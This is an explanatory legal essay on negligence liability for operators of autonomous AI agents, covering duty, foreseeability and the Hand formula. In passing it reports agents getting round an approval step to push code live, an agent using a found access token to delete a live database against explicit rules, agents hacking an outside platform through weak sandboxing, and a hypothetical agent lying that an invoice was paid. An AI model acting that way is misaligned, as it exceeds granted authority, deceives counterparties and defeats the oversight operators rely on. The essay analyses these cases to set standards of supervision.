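# Negligence and the duty to supervise autonomous AI agents

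## What an operator of AI agents is, and what negligence law asks

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, over several steps, with little human input. Its operator is the person or organisation that puts it to work, grants its permissions and can supervise it. Many statutes, including the EU's AI Act, use the term "deployer" instead. When an agent harms someone, for example by paying the wrong account or deleting records that others depend on, the injured person may sue the operator for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Negligence law is old and flexible, but it developed around people, premises and machines, and judges have so far had little occasion to decide what reasonable care requires of someone supervising a system that chooses its own next step.

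### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

An AI agent carries out the next step itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, attributes the technical difference to "scaffolding", software that connects the model to outside tools. Scaffolding can turn the model's output into a web search, a database query or running code.

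In the spring of 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives to work out who should be responsible for what AI agents do. The resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), bases its analysis on three features of agents that matter for liability: autonomy, planning and action through tools.

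Autonomy here means the degree to which the system runs without a person intervening between instruction and outcome. An agent that drafts a payment and waits for a person to approve it has less autonomy than one that makes purchases a manager reviews at the end of the week.

Planning covers breaking a goal into sub-tasks, choosing between ways of doing them, and trying something else when the first attempt fails. Trying something else is useful, but it often causes trouble too. The Singapore group discussed a company whose agent had fixed a bug and was ready to push the fix to the live system. The head of engineering was supposed to authorise the change but was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a workaround and pushed the fix anyway. Whatever the company's rule was, the agent had the technical means to get past it. It therefore helps to use "permission" only for the access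 an agent actually has, as distinct from what its instructions allow.

An AI agent with tools can act on a bad answer, so its mistakes can cause harm directly. How much damage it can do depends largely on which tools it has. An agent that can read a customer database can leak the records, and one that can also write to it can corrupt or delete them.

Some parts of such a system are predictable. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) compares traditional software to a vending machine, where a coin and a button produce a drink, and contrasts it with systems that derive their own rules from examples. Many agent products contain both kinds. The model's next step is hard to foresee, but the access controls around its tools are often ordinary rule-following code, which an operator can rely on in a way it cannot rely on a written instruction.

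### How widely companies use agents, and how independently

Large companies are well ahead of smaller ones in scaling AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people from May and June. Of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as "scaling", so the change over the year is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

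Agents do most of their work in software development. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers usage data that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, collected up to January 2026. The median stretch of work by Anthropic's coding agent without human intervention lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure from three months earlier.

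Those numbers are already old, and they measure what people let agents do, which can lag behind what agents are able to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates ability by how long a task would take a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended that series in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still fell short of people where the work needed judgment and had no checkable answer. Hong (2026) describes a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office tasks, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.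 So an agent can now work for a long time on its own and still make mistakes a competent colleague would not, which makes it awkward to supervise.

The volume of work agents produce also makes them hard to supervise. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. Anthropic sells these products and has rebuilt its work around them, so few other companies will be in this position yet. But the findings suggest that having a person check everything stops being realistic fairly early.

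Some companies have grown more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's August survey of organisations that run autonomous agents. 56% of respondents said they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. A 19-point fall in a month is steep enough that some of it may be due to differences in who answered.

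### Who is involved, and what each controls

Suppose a company that manages 900 rented flats uses an AI agent to handle repairs. The agent reads tenants' messages, ranks them by urgency, books contractors and pays their invoices. One night in January it marks a report of a dead boiler as a duplicate and closes it, and an elderly tenant ends up in hospital with hypothermia. At least six parties have some connection to what happened. The division of control below follows the one IMDA's group drew up.

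| Role | In the example | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying language model | Training, safety testing, guardrails, stated uses | How others adapt, prompt and use the model |
| Tool provider | Supplies the booking and payment connections | The tool's code, security, access controls and rate limits (caps on volume over a given time) | When the agent calls the tool, and in what context |
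| System provider | Builds the repairs agent and sells it | System prompts, choice of tools, features for approval and monitoring | How far the operator relies on the product, and the quality of the operator's data |
| Operator | The management company | The task, the agent's data and permissions, extra guardrails, oversight procedures | Design flaws inside the product, outages of outside tools |
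| End user | The employee who gives the agent its work | Prompts, watching it run, approvals at set points | Design flaws and outages |
| Third party | The tenant | Very little, beyond complaining or suing | Every decision in the chain |

The categories are loose. The group's working document lists nine, because it adds firms that host agent-building platforms and firms that provide or run the layer coordinating an agent's steps. One company can also hold several roles. If the management company had built the agent in-house, it would also be a system provider, with more control over the agent and more responsibility for it. If it bought a standard product, it may not have been able to change some settings.

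Knowledge of the circumstances and control over the model are split between different companies. The management company knows that its tenants are elderly and that it is January, but only the model developer, which has never heard of this building, can change how the model behaves everywhere. Interface calls the resulting difficulty the "many hands" problem, because a claimant may struggle to prove that any one of so many contributors caused the harm. The split also matters to operators because suppliers with more bargaining power often use their contracts to shift the legal burden onto them.

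### The elements of negligence

A claimant in negligence has to establish duty, breach, causation and recoverable damage. IMDA treats these elements as generally consistent across common law countries. For example, a supermarket freezer leaks into an aisle. Staff notice at nine in the morning, but nobody mops or puts out a sign, and at one o'clock a shopper slips and breaks a wrist.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given class of people. A shop clearly owes one to its customers. It is less clear whether an operator owes one to a stranger harmed by its agent. The answer depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable.

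Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, the level of care the court requires, which is usually that of a reasonably prudent person in the same circumstances. Interface points out that courts look to industry standards, official guidance, research and any applicable legal requirements to decide what that person would do, so the standard changes as knowledge of a risk improves. Courts may also compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. For example, mopping up a puddle costs little compared with the injury it could prevent, so leaving it for four hours when staff know about it likely falls below the standard.

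Causation means that the breach led to the injury. If the shopper tripped over a shoelace in a dry part of the aisle, a claim based on the leak fails, however careless the staff were.

Recoverable damage is a loss that the law compensates, that the claimant can prove and put a figure on, and that is not too remote from the breach. (US lawyers treat much of the remoteness question as "proximate cause".) The shopper could easily claim for the hospital bill and lost wages, but would find it much harder to claim the profit on a business deal they would have signed that afternoon. This element may be a problem in agent cases, because the harm will often be lost money or a lost opportunity without physical injury.

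The shopper carries the burden of proof throughout, although legislatures and courts sometimes ease or shift it where proving fault is unusually hard.

The same reasoning applies when the repairs agent takes the place of the freezer. The tenant has to identify something the management company should have done but did not, such as having a person review closed reports that mention heating, and show that it would have caught the mistake in time. Because the claim concerns the company's conduct, nobody has to prove that the agent was careless or decide whether software can be careless.

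### Other kinds of liability

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbouring mine, and its owner was liable without proof of negligence. Some members of IMDA's group thought the water's escape was a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were wary of classifying agents as dangerous things.

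Contractual liability comes from a promise. The management company and its software supplier can agree in advance who bears which loss. But ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a passer-by injured by the agent's mistake usually cannot rely on the supplier's terms.

Criminal liability leads to punishment by the state, and compensation is at most a side effect. Prosecutors must usually prove a blameworthy state of mind, or at least a failure of care far worse than ordinary negligence.

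### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

An AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot own property, so it could not pay damages, and a court could not meaningfully hold it to account. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on unintended harm, starts from the same position. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the July 2026 final version, AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on others. Herbosch cites a 2021 proposal by Alicia Lai to give AI systems personhood, but neither the Singapore group nor the taskforce treats AI personhood as current law.

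In law, an "agent" is a person with authority to act for another, the principal, in dealings with third parties, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. IMDA's group briefly considered whether the rules of agency could still make an operator responsible for what its software does, then gave priority to contract and tort. The group thought that when an AI agent follows its instructions, a court can disregard the software and look to whoever gave the instructions. When it departs from them, there may be no human intention behind the act, and a claim based on the operator's own lack of care becomes more attractive.

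### Which law applies, and how little the courts have settled

Most of the rules discussed here come from US common law, which judges develop case by case. The rest come from English, EU and Singapore law, where these differ or are more specific. The EU has no single law of negligence and leaves most questions of fault to its member states. But its revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for damage from defective AI systems that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

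Few courts have yet ruled on harm by agents. Even for AI in general, few cases have reached the courts, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a notice from a London barristers' chambers. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) likewise finds judicial authority limited. The precedent that IMDA's group discussed at most length, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), concerned trading programs that followed fixed rules. After a glitch, they had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The Singapore court upheld the trades because the programmer on the winning side had not known of any such mistake when writing the code. The group left open whether the same reasoning would hold for an AI agent, which may make choices its programmer never contemplated.

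Predictions mostly agree that existing law can deal with much of the harm from AI. The UK taskforce considers English law generally capable of doing so, most of IMDA's group expected contract and negligence to cover many agent cases with some adaptation, and Herbosch argues that tort law needs targeted refinement rather than an overhaul. The IMDA group included people from Google, Meta and OpenAI, who have an interest in the answer, but Herbosch, who works at a university, reaches much the same view. The group disagreed more sharply about proof. Some members thought courts could manage the evidence as they do in other technical disputes. Others thought a claimant might find it close to impossible to identify what had gone wrong inside the system, and so to win under any fault-based rule.

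## Deciding whether the operator owes a duty, and to whom

An operator can defeat a negligence claim, without defending its supervision, by persuading the court that it owed the claimant no duty of care. In the US, a judge usually decides whether a duty existed, so a claim that fails on that question never reaches a jury. The operator of an AI agent might argue that the agent acted on its own, that negligence law does not cover the kind of loss involved, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

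### Whether the operator can blame the agent

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested buying an ordinary ticket and claiming the discount after the trip, but it also linked to a page with the correct rule, that passengers had to apply before flying. The airline refused the refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

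Tribunal member Christopher Rivers thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, and described it as "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers. A California bill analysis, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), puts the award at $812.02, including fees.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, reports that the tribunal found a duty of care, an untrue statement, carelessness, reliance and loss. The airline itself was careless because, according to DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice*, it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

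*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. It does not bind any US court, and Hedley called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), a message to a mailing list for legal scholars. The case also concerned a statement on a company's own website, which is fairly different from an agent deleting a stranger's files. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

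California has since addressed the argument by statute. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section therefore covers operators as well as developers.

An independent act can sometimes break the legal link between carelessness and injury. For example, a contractor who leaves a trench unfenced may escape liability if a stranger deliberately pushes someone into it. AB 316 bars an operator from arguing that its own agent's act broke the link in this way.

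The statute still lets an operator produce evidence on causation and foreseeability, raise any other affirmative defence, and point to the fault of others, such as the developer, when the court divides responsibility. The claimant still has to prove breach. TechNet, a technology industry group, said the bill risked imposing strict liability, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) rejected that reading. The committee also doubted that the autonomy defence would have succeeded even without the bill, and the Senate analysts knew of no defendant who had won with it.

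So AB 316 probably changes less than its wording suggests, and it is unclear how far it limits arguments about foreseeability. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, describes the bill as an attempt to foreclose the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably. But the enacted text expressly allows evidence of foreseeability. In California, the management company whose repairs agent closed a report of a dead boiler could not argue that the agent closed the report and the company did not. It could probably still argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to mistake that report for a duplicate. Courts will have to decide at what point this argument becomes the barred defence in different words.

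Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, takes a similar view of agents. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, he added that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, calls his remarks the clearest message yet from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

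But it is an enforcement view. No rule, statute or court decision supports it, as Brinsa points out, and an injured person could not win a negligence claim by citing it. Ferguson has also taken a narrower view of liability than the remarks suggest. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. He thought a company that supplies a tool with lawful uses was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law.

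His account of the audit trails does not fit every incident either. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume holding the company's live database in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules, so it was not doing what it had been told, but it used only the access available to it. The permissions an operator grants are therefore a stronger basis for its responsibility than the instructions it writes.

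*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some experts think US law may not cover rogue agents. At least some of their doubt concerns laws that require intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped for agents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only if a person accesses a computer intentionally. Negligence does not require intent, so this gap should be smaller there.

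### Employee, borrowed car or ordinary tool

Courts usually reason about a new technology by analogy to something older, and the obvious analogy for an AI agent is an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. The analogy has some appeal because an operator also assigns the agent's work and profits from it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites work by Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis that develops this analogy. If courts adopted it in full, good supervision would still prevent accidents but would no longer be a defence, which comes close to strict liability.

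However, several parts of the doctrine do not carry over to AI agents. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and software owes nobody a duty to breach. A court would have to invent a standard of care for the agent itself, and it is unclear whether to compare the agent's conduct with that of a careful person or of other software. Agency law has a similar problem, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law that Kolt quotes, requires the agent to consent to the relationship, which an AI agent cannot do in the legal sense.

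The usual limit on an employer's liability also suits AI agents poorly. An employer can often avoid paying when a driver crashes on a long detour to see a friend, because the driver was no longer doing the job. The coding agent in the Singapore group's example was still doing its job, though in a way the company had forbidden, when it pushed a fix to the live system without approval.

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that a supplier of AI screening tools had acted as an agent of the employers using them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, cites the case. The alleged agent was Workday, a company that can make contracts and pay damages, so the decision does not support treating software as a legal agent.

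Negligent supervision is a better fit because it depends on the employer's own fault. An employer is liable if it knew or should have known that an employee posed a risk and did too little about it. A company whose agent has closed two heating complaints by mistake is in much the same position as one whose driver has had two crashes. Still, many US courts also require the employee to have committed a wrong, which raises the same difficulty as vicarious liability. The doctrine also relies on warning signs in one person's history. A newly released model may have little history, and the developer or other customers may hold whatever warnings exist.

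Comparing agents to staff also raises a more practical problem. Kolt argues that the standard ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at unprecedented speed and scale. A weekly review may be sensible for a clerk who issues 20 refunds a day but useless for an agent that issues 20 a second. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure that would make agents' activity visible and support liability for it. If he is right about monitoring, a court that asks only what a good manager of people would have done could set the standard too low.

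Negligent entrustment covers someone who hands a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it, such as an owner who lends a car to a friend known to drive drunk. It applies literally to a company that gives a powerful agent to an untrained employee, and more loosely to an operator that gives an agent the operator's own payment credentials. The comparison is useful because it draws attention to the decision to grant access, which the operator controls completely.

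The doctrine leaves out most of what supervision involves. The owner of the car can do little once the friend has driven away, but an operator can usually keep watching the agent, narrow its permissions or shut it down. The doctrine is also hard to apply to PocketOS, where nobody gave the agent the token and it found one in a file.

A claimant may not need these analogies, because California's general negligence statute makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care "in the management of his or her property or person". An agent that a company runs for its own business is at least something the company manages. The law on employees and borrowed cars would then mostly be useful for suggesting what a careful operator should have checked.

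### When the loss is only money

The duty to take care readily covers bodily injury and property damage, along with the financial losses that follow from them. But courts often refuse claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. US lawyers call this the economic loss rule, and its details vary by state.

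In the English case of *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor's workers cut the power cable to a steelworks. The company recovered for the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for the profit on four more batches it would have melted while the power was off. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2019, after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses that lost much of their trade could not recover those losses in negligence because the leak had not injured anyone in the businesses or damaged their property.

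Judges give two main reasons for the rule. One careless act can cause financial losses to a huge number of people, with no obvious limit. Businesses can also protect themselves through contracts and insurance, at least against the losses they can anticipate.

AI agents often cause purely financial loss, so the rule on such loss can decide whether a claimant has any case. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent mistakenly cancels a month of deliveries. The haulier can probably sue under its contract. The café beside the haulier's depot, which loses its lunchtime customers, has no contract and probably no negligence claim. It is less clear whether the rule covers deleted files, because courts have not settled whether lost data counts as damaged property.

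There are exceptions. Moffatt lost only money and still won, because courts have long allowed some claims by people who relied on careless information. A special relationship, such as that between a professional adviser and a client, can also create a duty. Fraud law also covers deliberate deception that causes only financial loss.

Fraud, though, requires someone who meant to deceive. Suppose an agent falsely tells a supplier that it has paid an invoice, in order to keep deliveries coming. If no person at the company intended the lie, the supplier may struggle to prove fraud, and the economic loss rule may bar a negligence claim. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care for such cases to cover economic or emotional injury when a model behaves "in a manner closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing". Courts would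 draw on the law of intentional torts and crimes to decide what qualifies.

Ramakrishnan's proposal concerns developers, who shape how a model behaves. An operator has less influence over whether a model tends to lie, but it chooses the tasks and permissions that determine how much harm a lie can do. A court could extend the wider duty to operators, but it would need further reasons.

Even then, the proposal would not cover ordinary mistakes. An agent that ruins a stranger's business by misplacing a decimal point has not done anything like fraud. Such mistakes are likely to be common, and a stranger who loses money because of one often has no claim in negligence. Negligence law may therefore give operators of agents that can cause only financial loss little reason to spend money protecting people they have no contract with.

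### What the operator should have foreseen

Foreseeability limits both the people to whom an operator owes a duty and the harms the duty covers. In the New York case of *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway staff helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a package from his arms. The package held fireworks, which exploded, and scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. The court found that the railway owed her no duty, because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing so far away.

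An agent's permissions largely determine whom it could foreseeably harm. A repairs agent that can only message tenants and book contractors mainly endangers those people and anyone else in the building. A coding agent with open internet access could harm almost anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Zweifel-Keegan attributes the incident to poor sandboxing, a failure to isolate the agents from outside systems. After incidents like this, a company that lets a similar agent reach the internet will find it harder to argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen harm to strangers.

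The harder disputes will be about how precisely someone had to foresee the harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to describe the exact chain of events. In one of his examples, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. It sounds foreseeable that a scheduling error could delay urgent treatment, but perhaps nobody had imagined the particular reason the agent ranked this patient too low.

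Abungu argues that courts should relax the requirement in favour of claimants, because developers are partly responsible for the unpredictability. Developers make what he calls abstraction choices, favouring accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can interpret and predict. On this view, it would be unfair for a developer to avoid liability by pointing to a feature of its own design.

The proposal would mainly change how courts decide duty, which in some states depends heavily on foreseeability. Judges would ask whether a broad category of harm is foreseeable, rather than whether the particular accident was. For example, they would accept that autonomous agents can foreseeably cause physical injury through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing something other than what people intended). Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause,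 so a developer would not become liable for every freak accident. The proposal covers only personal injury and is aimed at developers.

Some states already come close to this. Arizona's courts no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a motorist died after hitting a lorry whose driver had stopped beside a California freeway for a snack. California's Supreme Court asked whether careless stopping beside a freeway could foreseeably lead to that general kind of collision, and found a duty. Abungu would not change the law in these states, so his reform would matter most where judges still examine the details of a case at the outset.

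Other scholars think existing doctrine mostly resolves the question, because a defendant need only foresee the general type of harm. Herbosch takes this view, and Gabriel Weil, whose work Abungu discusses, recommends a similarly broad approach to proximate cause. Blycha and colleagues trace the principle to cases including *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an unforeseeable explosion, and he was severely burned. The House of Lords still held the Post Office liable, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them.

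Blycha and colleagues apply this directly to operators. In published incidents, agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so an operator knows or ought to know that this can happen. The agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk and cannot excuse the operator. This seems a better argument against operators than Abungu's, since most operators had no say in how opaque the model was, but they did choose to give an unpredictable system a particular job and set of permissions.

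Judges applying the principle must still decide how broadly to define the type of harm. Almost any harm is foreseeable if the category is "an agent makes a mistake and someone suffers". Abungu cites Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, who found it unclear how courts would decide which injuries from AI are unforeseeable, and two judges could easily disagree about the same accident. The boiler case should be one of the easier ones, because the management company knew that it housed elderly people and that a missed heating repair in January could put one of them in hospital, even if it never imagined its agent confusing two messages.

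## Working out how much supervision is reasonable

If an operator owes a duty, the court must then decide whether the operator's supervision met the standard of care. Reasonable care does not require every possible precaution, because some cost far more than the harm they prevent. The best-known method for deciding which precautions are required comes from an American case about a barge that sank with nobody on board.

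### Carroll Towing and the Hand formula

On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines carelessly, and all six barges drifted down the river. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and had not come back.

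The barge's owner sued for its losses. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the owner had also been careless and so should bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of cases on absent attendants and found no general rule. He explained that there could not be one, because how much care an owner must take depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under what lawyers call the Hand formula, an owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if B < P × L.

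Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so an attendant has to be able to go ashore sometimes. Barges were constantly being moved in and out during wartime, so the owner should have expected some careless handling. The court held only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. It left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

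The owner recovered all of its loss from the collision but only two-thirds of its loss from the sinking. The court treated the losses differently because the attendant could not have stopped the barge from drifting, since the tug's men would have ignored him, but he could have noticed the leak and called for help. Supervising an agent can likewise be worth the money even where nobody could have prevented the original mistake, because a supervisor may still be able to limit the harm.

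### Adding precautions one at a time

The formula compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. If an accident would cause a loss of L and has a yearly chance P of happening, the expected harm is P × L a year. A precaution that costs B a year and removes the risk completely is therefore worth taking whenever B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk completely. If a precaution lowers the chance of harm from P₁ to P₂, reasonable care requires it when its burden is less than the expected loss it prevents, or B < (P₁ − P₂) × L. The loss, L, includes harm to other people as well as the operator's own losses, and the burden, B, includes delay and inconvenience as well as money.

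A hypothetical hosting firm uses an agent to manage its clients' storage. The agent has a 2% chance each year of deleting client data worth $5 million, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. The firm is considering three precautions, each added to the ones before it.

| Added precaution | Added yearly cost | Yearly chance of deletion | Expected harm prevented | Does reasonable care require it? |
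|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps and delays on deletions | $10,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.8% | $60,000 | Yes |
| Human approval of deletions | $25,000 | Falls from 0.8% to 0.2% | $30,000 | Yes |
| Round-the-clock human watching | $120,000 | Falls from 0.2% to 0.08% | $6,000 | No |

Testing the precautions as a package would give the wrong answer. Together they cost $155,000 and prevent $96,000 of expected harm, so the firm could argue that it did not need to take any of them. Comparing each precaution with the original risk can make it seem more worthwhile than it is. If human approval cost $35,000, that would be less than the original $100,000 of expected harm, but more than the $30,000 that approval would prevent once the caps had removed most of that harm.

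The example also suggests how accurate the figures need to be. The caps would be worth their cost even if the firm had overestimated the risk fivefold, while round-the-clock watching would be worth its cost only if the risk were more than 20 times higher. Human approval is justified by a much smaller margin. The table assumes the reviewer stops three-quarters of the wrong deletions that get past the caps. If a bored reviewer stopped only half of them, approval would prevent $20,000 of harm at a cost of $25,000, and the formula would no longer require it.

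With caps and approval in place, a 0.2% chance of deletion remains, which is an expected harm of $10,000 a year. This is the residual harm, the expected harm that remains after all reasonable precautions. A client whose data is deleted anyway would normally lose a negligence claim, because the firm took reasonable care.

### Estimating the risk from an agent that keeps changing

The 2% is the hardest figure in the example to obtain. If the agent makes 20,000 changes to storage a year, a 2% yearly chance of disaster means about one disaster per million changes. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher, the firm would need roughly three million trial changes without a disaster, and the developer might well replace the model before the firm had finished testing it.

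The risk is easier to estimate in parts. For example, tests might show that the agent tries to delete the wrong data once in every 10,000 changes, or about twice a year. If the firm's access checks block 99% of those attempts, the yearly chance of a disaster is again about 2%. The firm can measure an error rate of one in 10,000 with tens of thousands of trials, and repeat the trials whenever the model changes. The access checks are ordinary code that stays the same when the model changes, but their 99% success rate may fall because a more capable agent may find a way round them. The agent at PocketOS did something similar when it found an access token in an unrelated file.

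Testing an agent once on each task is not enough, because it may pass a task that it sometimes fails. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of failing each of 100 tasks on any given try. One round of tests would show about three failures. If the firm ran every task five times, and the tries were independent, the agent would fail about 14 of the tasks at least once.

Failures may also depend on how a request is worded. An operator should test the agent's real tasks repeatedly and with different wording, especially tasks that could do serious damage.

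Other companies' accidents are another source of evidence. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* proposes that operators report major failures and near misses to a central database, much as the US drug regulator collects reports of side effects. Once a type of failure had appeared there often enough, a company could no longer call it unforeseeable. The database would be less useful for estimating P, because it would count failures but not the times agents did the same work safely.

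Htin also thinks the formula can break down when B, the burden of a precaution, becomes too large. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that no doctor can see, a doctor cannot check each result, and the burden of checking "approaches infinity". This seems to show only that reasonable care does not require the doctor's check, not that the formula fails. The hospital might still have to order a second kind of scan or stop using the tool for some patients, and a court can apply the formula to each of those precautions separately.

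Operators that cannot put numbers on a risk can at least rank it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, much like P and L, and lists the factors that raise each. An agent is more likely to go wrong if it plans its own work, handles complex tasks or reads untrusted material from the web. The impact is greater if it can reach sensitive data, change records as well as read them, or take irreversible actions.

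One of IMDA's case studies covers Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles the safest 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells the platform behind this agent, and the case study gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell whether the company chose the right level of supervision for each type of request. But a written assessment like this would help an operator show a court that it had considered the risk beforehand.

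### Custom, statutes and a company's own rules

Real courts seldom have figures like the hosting firm's. In October 2003 the assistant captain of a Staten Island ferry lost awareness at the controls, and the ferry hit a pier at full speed, killing eleven people. The captain was at the other end of the ferry preparing for an inspection. A mate was in the pilothouse with the assistant captain, but he had no duties there, could not see out from his seat, and noticed nothing until the crash.

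In *In re City of New York* (2008), the same appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Katzmann, applied the Hand formula to whether a ferry should have had a second person on watch. The burden was small because the ferry already carried enough crew, who would only have had to reschedule their other work. The probability of the accident was also very small, but the possible harm was enormous. Katzmann found the comparison inconclusive, described Hand's test as "more of an analytic framework than an actual formula", and turned to regulations and industry custom for help.

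A Coast Guard regulation required large passenger vessels to have at least one crew member on watch besides the pilot. The ferry was free, so the regulation, which covered vessels with paying passengers, did not strictly apply. The court saw no reason why safety should depend on whether passengers paid, so it adopted the same standard. Reasonable care required one more attentive person, but not a second licensed pilot. The mate did not count as that person. A company that assigns someone to supervise an agent but gives that person no way to see what the agent is doing could run into the same problem.

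If the regulation had applied, breaking it would have been negligence in itself, which US lawyers call negligence per se. Complying with a statute is usually good evidence of care, but a defendant who complied can still lose. A rule that does not apply can still influence a court, as this one did. A claimant in New York could therefore cite the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though an American judge would probably give it less weight than a Coast Guard rule for similar ships.

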